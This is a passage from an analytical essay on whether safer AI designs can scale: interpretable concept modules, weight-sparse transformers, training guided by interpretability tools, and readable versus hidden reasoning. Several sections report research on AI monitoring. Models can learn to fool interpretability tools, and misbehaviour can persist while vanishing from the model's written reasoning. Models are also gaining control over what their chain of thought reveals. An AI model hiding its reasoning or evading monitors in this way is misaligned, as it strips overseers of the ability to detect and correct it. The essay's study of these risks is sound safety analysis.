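The reply that the bitter lesson leaves room to choose among comparable methods depends on how much the tied designs differ. Some differ little. The xLSTM that Beck's team tested has the same alternating structure as a transformer and the same kind of layers in between. The main difference is that one component uses recurrence instead of attention. The team also trained both on the same data with the same settings. Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ more in how they process a picture, but in Smith's comparison both learned to reproduce people's labels for images.

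Diffusion is the most distinctive of the designs that kept pace, because it changes the training task and the order in which a model writes. It is also the only one that clearly needs more compute, though the gap shrinks as the model becomes more like a word-by-word model. Tay's slopes suggest the same tendency, since designs close to the standard transformer generally scaled most like it. xLSTM is one exception, because it succeeded with a component that looked risky given earlier results. These results suggest that developers have a real choice of architecture, and can depart further from the standard design if they use perhaps 3 to 13 times as much compute.

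All of these models are still neural networks that learn from large collections of human text or labelled images. The choice of architecture also doesn't determine whether training rewards outcomes or whether the model reasons in text. Evidence that xLSTM matches a transformer therefore doesn't show how much performance a model would lose by avoiding those rewards or keeping its reasoning readable. Advocates of a safer method can cite these studies to show that an alternative can match the standard approach, but they need separate measurements to show that their own method does.

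Paradigms that learn to predict different things are harder to compare. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, for example by predicting the next frames of a video, so researchers can't plot its errors on the same scaling curve as a language model's. Sahoo and colleagues warn that the usual loss figures aren't comparable even between families of text diffusion models, because each family's figure is a different approximation.

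Studies based on equal loss therefore tend to compare similar architectures. They can't show whether a world model, or the kind of system Sutton expects to learn from experience, would scale as well as a language model. A comparison on shared tasks could show this if developers counted all the computation that went into each system, including any used to simulate an environment.

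## Measured costs of models built to be interpretable

The comparisons between architectures measured only efficiency. Researchers at two companies have also measured the overhead of building a language model whose workings people can partly read. Guide Labs reports a small overhead that does not grow with scale, while researchers at OpenAI report a compute penalty of 100 to 1,000 times.

### Routing predictions through named concepts

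An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and a final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Guide Labs, a company whose business is interpretable models, inserts a *concept module* between those two steps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, split the hidden state into three parts:

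$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ combines concepts from a fixed list of 33,732 with names people can understand, and $\hat{u}$ combines about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the concepts don't capture. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual.

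In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". A developer can strengthen or suppress a concept by editing its contribution, without retraining the model.

Guide Labs taught the model these concepts by using software to label more than a trillion tokens of text, passage by passage. The model learns to predict the text, detect the labelled concepts, and keep the named and unnamed concepts from duplicating each other.

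A fixed list of human concepts is close to what Sutton warns against. If his warning applies here, the list should hold a model back more as the model grows.

### How far the small overhead has held

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained models at three sizes with and without the interpretability module, and the accuracy curves nearly overlapped.

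In a fuller test in the 2026 report, Madsen's team trained word-by-word models and diffusion models, each with and without the module, at several sizes for each of four compute budgets. They conclude that the module adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". The table gives the exponents from their fitted loss curves and the floors from a separate fit.

| Type of model | Exponent, plain | Exponent, with module | Floor, plain | Floor, with module |
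|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.060 | 0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

Madsen's team think the steeper slopes for models with the module are probably misleading. Taken literally, the figures imply that the module's penalty shrinks with scale and that these models, which also have a lower floor, would eventually overtake the plain ones. But the concept list is the same length at every size, so the module makes up 89% of all parameters in the smallest network, whose transformer has 9 million. This handicaps the small models and makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is. At 8 billion parameters, the module is only about 4% of the model and, by the team's formula, adds roughly 3% to the computation per token.

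The main claim is harder to judge because the handicap shrinks as models grow. If the concept list held larger models back slightly more, the shrinking handicap could hide that effect.

The tested range is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude of compute that the team describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* lists budgets from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the plain models, a factor of 17, and from $10^{19}$ to about $3\times10^{20}$ for those with the module, a factor of 31. The two ranges overlap only between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. The total range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, the company's 8-billion-parameter model, which used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations and has no plain counterpart for comparison.

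In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a diffusion model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. A curve fitted to smaller models predicted that it would reach a loss of 2.61, but it reached 2.72. If the loss above the lowest achievable level falls with computation at an exponent of 0.15, closing that gap would take about 2.8 times as much computation. We can't tell whether the interpretability module caused the gap without an otherwise identical model that lacks it.

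Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%, and their developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B's result is respectable for a model with such constraints. But the models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the module.

Steerling-8B also needs extra training compute because it uses diffusion. Wang's team estimated that diffusion multiplies training compute by 3 to 13 for the designs they tested. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability. A diffusion model learns during training what a hidden token means, so researchers can hide a word in the prompt and measure how much the answer changes. The "fixed offset" doesn't include the extra compute for diffusion, because it compares diffusion models only with other diffusion models.

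### What the residual hides

The residual may explain much of why the module reduces performance so little. Madsen's team define the residual as whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The final layer therefore receives the same numbers from a given transformer with or without the module. During training, the team sometimes remove the residual at random, which pushes the model to rely on the concepts. In the finished Steerling-8B, the concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to each score, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts.

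The team also tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the improvement over chance. The team kept the residual, partly because they did not know how the loss would grow at larger scale. The design without a residual is the better test of Sutton's worry, but the team measured its loss at only one model size.

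This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results. The equations Ismail and colleagues published have no residual, yet their curves with and without the module nearly overlapped. Other differences between the two designs may explain the discrepancy.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), reports that strict concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information that the concepts don't cover. Designers can add a side channel to recover that information, but then part of the prediction no longer goes through the concepts.

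A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Editing a concept does change the output, so the objection goes too far if it means that the concepts do nothing. But most of the computation happens in the transformer's earlier layers, which the module leaves as hard to interpret as before. Madsen and colleagues say they make no claim about every neuron, and they acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender.

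Control through the concepts was imperfect too. Steering an early version of Steerling-8B towards particular concepts made its text less fluent, and some of the rarer concepts never activated. After more training, which included steering, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of fluency and use of the concept. Before that training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

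### Whether larger models are easier to read

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) reports that models with the concept module became easier to interpret as they got larger. Many researchers expect the opposite, on the grounds that larger models pack more features into the same space. In the paper, larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated the named concepts more cleanly from the unnamed ones. More training text brought the words that each concept promotes closer to the concept's human label.

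Model size and the amount of data together explained 62% to 94% of the variation in these measures, so the trends are reasonably clear. However, Guide Labs designed the measures, which test only the module. A larger model could separate its concepts better in the last step while its earlier layers became harder to understand.

The improvement isn't automatic either. In the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the separation between named and unnamed concepts got much worse. Madsen's team traced this partly to a training schedule that had looked harmless in their small experiments. The same schedule also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with a different schedule more than reversed that drop and improved the separation. Compared with what the small models had led the team to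 expect, the finished model separated its concepts better, but slightly less of each prediction went through them.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the inner layers themselves readable. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron has many connections, and the network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. The OpenAI team allowed each neuron only a few connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

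The team then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit for one task, closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end.

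Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested inside each other by averaging a signal over the whole passage. From this, the researchers predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. They then tested it and the model did fail, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit. Long lists also caused failures in dense models of similar ability.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models.

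The OpenAI team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. On Epoch AI's central growth figures, the extra training computation alone would delay sparse models by 14 to 21 months. The cost of running them is a bigger obstacle, since few customers would pay a hundred times as much for the same answer.

Some of this waste looks avoidable. Many neurons do nothing, and the training procedure still calculates updates for all the weights, including those it then sets to zero. But the team think these networks will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

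When the team made a network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without making the networks harder to interpret. They report the compute penalty as a range rather than a curve over model size, so we can't tell whether it grows with scale.

### Why the two penalties differ so much

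Guide Labs adds one module near the end of the network and leaves the transformer's main calculations unchanged. The module's size grows in proportion to the network's width, while the transformer's grows with the square of the width multiplied by the number of layers, so the module makes up a smaller share of larger models. Weight sparsity instead restricts every layer by setting weights to zero. AI chips gain little from these scattered zeros because they are built to multiply full blocks of numbers quickly.

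The concept module can show that "Risk and Danger" contributed to a word, whereas a sparse circuit shows the steps that produced the word. Someone trying to find out whether a model is deceiving its users would probably need those steps. Two designs are too few to establish that deeper understanding always requires giving up more, but the damage from removing Guide Labs' residual is some further evidence for this.

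A developer might benefit from a sparse model without selling it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, the dense model became much more likely to close it with the other kind. They suggest training such a sparse copy only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. The penalty would then be a research expense, and customers could keep using the dense model. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

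### Guiding what a model learns

Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability tools, proposes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* to leave the network as it is and use interpretability to control what it learns. This resembles Olah's deliberate design, applied during training.

A model trained on mathematics problems solved in the style of a pirate will get better at mathematics and also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire's tools split the change that each example would make to the model into labeled parts, such as "pirate speech". A person, or another AI system following written principles, could then choose which parts the model should learn.

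Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't oppose training. To reduce false statements, it built a detector that reads a model's internal state, ran it on a frozen copy of the model, and used the results as rewards. Goodfire reports that this worked well, and that the detector could still recognise false statements in the trained model.

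In the essay, Goodfire argues that this approach is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it doesn't hard-wire human ideas into the model. The approach puts more computation into backpropagation, the general procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight in a neural network, so Goodfire expects to get more from each unit of computation.

Deciding that the model should learn mathematics without the pirate talk does express a human preference, but that preference is about how the model should behave, not how to solve equations. Any reward expresses a preference of this kind, including the reward for winning at Go, and Sutton doesn't object to rewards. So the basic method is general, and the bitter lesson isn't an argument against it.

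The case is weaker when people make finer choices. In Goodfire's example, the same update also strengthened encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So". The essay treats these as largely irrelevant, but such transitions may help a model move from one step of reasoning to the next. A filter that removes whatever looks useless to people could do more harm as the model improves, like the hand-written rule that cats have pointed ears. Goodfire's long-term aim is to specify complex computations inside a model, which would be even closer to the hand design Sutton warns against.

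An AI system might make these choices better than a person, and might improve with more computation. That would have to be tested, and the essay includes no scaling curve. Goodfire says it still needs to understand how the effectiveness of its techniques changes with model size. It also accepts that any tool used during training must save at least as much computation as it uses. A method that is general in Sutton's sense can still use more than it saves.

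Training a model with an interpretability tool also poses a safety risk. The model may learn to fool the tool, which would then be less useful as an independent check. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and checking the model with another, but says this approach needs extensive testing before anyone uses it on a frontier model.

### Whether safer means less scalable

Built-in safety features don't always make a paradigm less competitive. The concept module builds in tens of thousands of human concepts, and Guide Labs found no growing penalty in the range it tested. Some transparent designs are less competitive, though. Gao, Meng and colleagues cite evidence that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which are made of simple functions that people can plot as curves, tend to do worse than standard networks as they get larger. Developers would have to measure the penalty for each design.

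The evidence also concerns transparency, which is only one part of safety. Guide Labs' named concepts mostly describe the topic of a passage. A model could discuss investing with every relevant concept correctly labelled and still give advice that its own information suggested was bad.

Direct comparisons between models with the concept module and plain models stop at $10^{20}$ operations, about 1/760 of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. Developers of other open models of that size used up to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. Training a plain version of Steerling-8B on the same data would extend the comparison considerably. This would be expensive but feasible for a well-funded laboratory, since Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. Training models without the residual at several sizes would be cheaper and would show more directly whether a fixed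 set of concepts limits larger models.

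## Written reasoning and hidden reasoning as rival options

AI models can use written reasoning (chain of thought), which people can read, or hidden reasoning (latent reasoning, or "neuralese"), which people can't. The choice between them is the closest thing to a current test of whether safety researchers can influence how AI is built. If hidden reasoning turns out to be more efficient, developers will have to decide how much efficiency to give up for readable reasoning.

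### How each method carries a result forward

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, counts how many operations in a row Qwen3-235B, a deep open transformer, can perform before it writes a token. The model has 94 layers, each with five operations that must happen one after another, so a single pass through the network can chain 470 operations. If a problem needs a longer chain, the model has to save an intermediate result and start another pass.

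With written reasoning, the model saves its result as a token. The last layer produces a vector, $h_t$. The model converts this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and feeds it into the next pass as the input $e_{t+1}$:

$$p(x_{t+1}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = \text{Embed}(x_{t+1})$$

Here $W$ turns the vector into scores, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and Embed looks up the chosen token's own vector. The simplest form of latent reasoning skips the token and feeds the vector straight back:

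$$e_{t+1} = h_t$$

The vector can hold far more information than a token. One token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model could never use all of that room, and a transformer that writes its reasoning can also use vectors from earlier passes. But each layer can use only what the layers below it computed, so a finished result can return to the first layer only as a token.

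Picking a token also commits the model to one path. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this makes exact calculation possible, but an early mistake can spoil the later steps. A vector could keep several possibilities open.

### Meta's Coconut experiment

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested this idea at Meta with a method they call Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They started with GPT-2, a small and old language model, and trained it on problems with written solutions. Then they replaced the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, using one or two vectors for each step, until the model wrote no reasoning. Training rewarded the model only for predicting the remaining text, and the researchers never specified what a vector should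 contain.

The team compared Coconut with a GPT-2 trained to write out every step. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic tests, and ProsQA, which the team designed, has more reasoning paths that don't lead to the answer. GSM8K is a set of school math problems. The token counts include Coconut's vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a written token.

| Test | Written reasoning, accuracy | Tokens | Coconut, accuracy | Tokens |
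|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 98.8% | 92.5 | 99.8% | 9.0 |
| ProsQA | 77.5% | 49.4 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| GSM8K | 42.9% | 25.0 | 34.1% | 8.2 |

On ProntoQA, Coconut did as well as written reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens. It did much better on ProsQA, where the problems involve chains of made-up categories. In one ProsQA example, the model that wrote out its reasoning reached a dead end and invented a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus", to continue.

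To find out what Coconut did instead, Hao's team made it switch to text after one or two vectors and recorded the probability of each possible next step. The most likely step had a probability of 33% after one vector, but after two, the model assigned a probability of 87% to a step on a different branch. The researchers infer that Coconut was exploring several branches at once and dropping the bad ones.

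Coconut's control experiments show that nearly all of its lead on ProsQA came from the gradual training schedule rather than from passing vectors. With the same training but a meaningless pause token in place of each vector, the model scored 96.6%. With nothing in place of the removed steps, it scored 95.5%. Written reasoning was also weak on ProsQA, since a model trained to answer with no reasoning scored 76.7%.

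Vectors did help on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 24.1% with pause tokens and 21.6% with neither. But the larger capacity of vectors made a clear difference only on this test, which was also the one test where writing the steps out beat Coconut.

Coconut also depended on the written reasoning it was meant to replace. When Hao's team trained a model on vectors from the start, without gradually removing written steps, the model scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than one with no reasoning. Training was slow too, because a problem with six vectors needs seven passes, one after another.

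### Looped models and the question of scale

A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, which lengthens the chain of hidden operations without adding parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. They used 7.7 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text for models of that size. With four loops, the models matched standard transformers of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

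This advantage is in parameters rather than computation, since running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 10 billion once, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter model needs. Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, so it may use less computation on average, and a smaller model needs less memory. But other developers trained the standard models on different data, so the comparison doesn't measure how much training computation looping saves or wastes.

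In smaller controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. The looped models were much better at combining facts, as we would expect if their advantage comes from longer chains of operations.

Zhu's team also present looping as a safety improvement. Ouro gave fewer harmful answers as the number of loops increased, and its hidden steps agreed with its final answers better than written reasoning usually does. That agreement is useful, but a person still can't read the hidden steps. Even if a vector reliably predicts bad financial advice, people can't learn from it why the model is about to give that advice.

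Neither experiment establishes that the advantage holds at larger scale. Hao's team used one small model, and Zhu's team released models in two sizes that differ by less than a factor of two. To compare the methods properly, someone would have to train both at several sizes with equal computation, as researchers have done for LSTMs and diffusion models. *13 Arguments* notes that Coconut and another recurrent model from 2025 didn't score well enough on benchmarks for anyone to scale them up.

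### Lasting facts and head starts

The post lists six arguments for expecting a switch to neuralese and seven against. Some rest on lasting facts about computation, and others on advantages that written reasoning has because people developed it first. Those advantages could disappear, so the distinction matters for long-term forecasts.

The best argument for switching to hidden reasoning is that text loses information, and this loss will persist. It may even grow, since larger models use longer vectors while a token still conveys only about 17 bits. But losing information does not necessarily mean losing much performance. The post suggests that discarding detail could help because it frees the early layers for other work, and discrete symbols may be easier to correct than continuous values. Coconut's results with pause tokens also suggest that a model can have a lot of extra capacity and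 use little of it.

A related argument is that a model with hidden reasoning can do everything a model with written reasoning can, because it could still write when writing is better. This is true of an ideal model, but the argument doesn't account for how hard such a model is to train.

Text has its strongest advantage in training. A transformer can learn from all the tokens in a passage at once, because the whole text is already there. If each token's calculation needs the finished vector from the previous token, the calculations have to run one after another, and chips sit idle. This difference is also lasting, but its importance depends on how companies train models. It matters most in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Until recently, companies spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on later training. According to the post, xAI's announcement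 of Grok 4 implied that the two amounts had become equal.

Looping largely avoids the problem, since a model can run each loop on all the tokens of a passage at once. But it makes every pass take longer, so the developer can fit fewer passes into a training run of fixed length. A few loops are therefore much easier to add to a large model than a long chain of vectors.

Written reasoning's clearest head start over hidden reasoning is the supply of human text. People have published vast numbers of worked solutions, explanations and arguments in words, and nobody has an archive of reasoning in vectors. Models pretrained on this text need little extra training to reason in writing, while Coconut models had to learn from written solutions before they could reason in vectors. A company that switched to hidden reasoning would also have to retrain its models and rebuild tools that assume readable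 text. These advantages are strong against methods like Coconut, but weaker against looping, which Ouro learned from ordinary text during pretraining.

Researchers have known for about thirty years that recurrent networks are difficult to train, and according to the post, someone would have found an easy solution by now if one existed. But LSTMs looked hopeless at scale until researchers redesigned them, so the long record of failure could partly reflect a lack of effort.

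Readable reasoning also has business value. Customers use it to work out why a model ignored an instruction, and companies use it to detect misuse. One reader of the post added that a model could review its own written reasoning, insert a correction, and learn from the improved version, so readable text would also help make models more capable. The post's author thought models with hidden reasoning might learn to do something similar. These benefits last only as long as the text reveals what the model is doing, and they don't come from scaling or history.

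A prediction market cited in the post gave a 47% chance that the first AI systems to transform society will reason mainly in text. The author was slightly more optimistic, but not confident. If models that reason in neuralese, which people can't read, became much more capable, the author thought companies would be unlikely to keep reasoning readable for long for safety alone.

### What developers have said and done

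Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. This was only a recommendation, so they could still work on hidden reasoning. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both this paper and the one on Ouro.

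In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) called it good luck that transformers had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, because each pass through the model is too short, and that they had difficulty leaving information out of that text. Korbak's main worry was that the field would move to architectures that do more of their reasoning in vectors.

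AI developers may have started to move towards hidden reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, September 2026) discusses a report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

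On that figure, Astra is far from full neuralese. *13 Arguments* sets the threshold at 10,000 operations in a row with no readable step, which is about 21 passes through Qwen3-235B. Astra still writes out its reasoning, and OpenAI still monitors it. Astra seems to be the first leading model publicly reported to use looping, but companies publish so little about their architectures that there could be others.

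Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about twice the depth of GPT-4, but feared it could lead to many more loops. Greenblatt had earlier doubted that anyone could make a very different, safer paradigm competitive. Here he was asking companies to keep a safer method they already used, which is a much more modest kind of steering because nobody has to invent a rival to transformers or persuade customers to switch to it.

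However, keeping the architecture may not be enough. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about what their written reasoning should look like. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. Six months later, OpenAI's system card for Astra reported that the model followed such instructions 61% of the time on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16% for its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra was by far the best of OpenAI's models at solving problems without writing down any reasoning, although the test questions may have leaked into its training data.

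OpenAI's researchers attributed the change mainly to greater intelligence and said that looping had contributed little. In November they published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models can do more without written reasoning when pretraining makes them better at predicting text or when the architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

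Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, likewise wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is diminishing. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and offers a way to measure "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of operations a model can perform without writing anything readable. Outsiders could then use these figures instead of relying on a chief scientist's social media post.

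### How far the text can be trusted

Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, even in a plain transformer. Hao and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's explanation differed from the process that produced its answer. Training can make this worse. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model for writing down bad intentions. Most of the misbehaviour continued but no longer appeared in the model's written reasoning.

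Written reasoning is still useful for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. Even with Astra, OpenAI says that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions remain reliable in practice. The safety advantage is real but limited, so a developer should be willing to give up only a limited amount of performance for it.

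### Which reply the case supports

The bitter lesson doesn't favour written or hidden reasoning, since a model can use more computation by writing more tokens or by running more loops. The reply about what the lesson covers therefore holds here. But nobody has published measurements, at several model sizes, of how much more compute one method needs to match the other, so we don't know whether they scale similarly well.

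The reply about the order of development has better support. Human text existed first, developers built their training methods around it, and Coconut could not learn to reason in vectors without it. This is good evidence that a head start affects which method prevails. But developers adopted written reasoning because it made models more capable, so this is weaker evidence that people can give a method a head start because it is safer. OpenAI may have limited Astra's depth to help with monitoring, which would be a small example of safety concerns steering development. Or it may have done so because deeper models are slow to train. OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell.

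The case that safety researchers must adapt would be much stronger if a fair comparison showed that the advantage of hidden reasoning grows with scale. A constant advantage would matter less. If written reasoning always needed twice as much training computation, it would lag by about two months on Epoch AI's central growth figures. The computation needed to run the model could be a bigger problem, since written reasoning used roughly ten times as many tokens on ProntoQA.

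They would also be right if written reasoning became uninformative without anyone switching away from it. The pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that the better a model predicts text, the more it can do without writing out its reasoning. Every developer is trying to improve prediction. If the trend continues, a company could refuse to use loops or vectors and still end up with a model whose text leaves out the reasoning that matters. This is the most worrying evidence in the case, because scaling itself would cause the problem and no head start could change that.

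There is some evidence that developers can resist the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. The method needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from ordinary models. This is adapting, because it improves the prevailing paradigm. But it would also make steering more worthwhile, since there is little point in protecting written reasoning that has stopped being informative. It remains to be seen whether such training still works, with tradeoffs developers will accept, on models that can do as much without writing as Astra can.

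## Why some scalable methods are developed before others

Written reasoning got ahead of hidden reasoning partly because people had already written so much text. Other methods have got ahead because they suited the chips on sale at the time, or because researchers had spent years learning how to train them. If such a head start decides which method prevails, people can influence the result by choosing what to work on early, but early work on a safer method achieves much less if the head start only delays a better method by a few years.

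### The hardware lottery

A research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if a rival idea is better. Sara Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), using deep neural networks as her main example. Researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963 and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but most of the field did not consider deep networks promising until decades later.

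Unsuitable chips were a large part of the reason. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and many of those multiplications can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one by one and fetches data from memory through a single channel. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, carry out many simple operations at once. Researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

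Researchers who encoded human knowledge as logical rules had two programming languages that suited their work, LISP and Prolog, and in the 1980s they also had several special-purpose computers. For decades, the available tools therefore favoured an approach that should lose according to Sutton's lesson. It did lose, but the timing depended on the GPU, a chip designed for graphics rather than AI.

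The delay can be much longer. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Other people rediscovered several of his ideas a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

Hooker also describes capsule networks, which may have lost out because of the available chips. They were designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, because some of their operations aren't matrix multiplications. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on better-suited chips. The main weakness of the argument is that such questions are hard to answer, as Hooker acknowledges. Successful methods do suit the chips they run on, but that may be partly because chip companies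 design for methods that have already succeeded.

Transformers suit GPUs especially well because nearly all their computation is matrix multiplication and, unlike LSTMs, they can train on a whole passage at once. But this isn't the only reason they replaced LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the two designs by arithmetic operations rather than hours on a chip, and LSTMs still fall further behind as the models grow, so chips better suited to LSTMs would not have closed that gap.

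Available chips put weight-sparse transformers, a more alignable method, at a disadvantage. In 2020 Hooker noted that existing chips couldn't exploit scattered zeros and expected the next few generations to correct this. Five years later, OpenAI's interpretable sparse networks still gained little from their zeros. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could also lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. That is a weaker example, because text diffusion models consist mostly of transformer layers, and Wang's team measured their penalty in arithmetic operations too.

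According to Hooker, a new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and a chip pays off only if people keep using it for more than three years. Companies therefore wait until a method has proved successful before making chips for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. A safety researcher can more cheaply design the safer method around operations that GPUs already do well. The developers of xLSTM did something like this when they made a recurrent network that could process a whole passage in parallel.

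### Hooker on the limits of scaling

Hooker (2024) later asked, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, whether bigger is always better, because some regulations single out AI models by how much computation went into training them. The later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes these results to techniques that add little training computation, such as learning from another model's outputs.

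These comparisons show that recipes improved a great deal in a few years. They don't show that computation stopped mattering, since training a small model on more text can use a lot of it. All four models are transformers, so the comparisons provide little evidence about rival architectures.

Two years later, in the talk *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, Hooker (2026) predicted more narrowly that leading companies won't make their pretrained models another four times larger with the current architecture. Hooker added that a new architecture could change this. If the prediction is right, companies will have more reason to try alternatives, but they will want ones that perform better, which may not be safer.

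### What researchers learn from small experiments

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study by Grace of five areas, including chess, Go and physics simulation, in which gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Grace considered these estimates optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure fields that are improving quickly. Still, chess and Go are two of Sutton's own examples, and progress in both required people to find better methods as well as buy faster machines.

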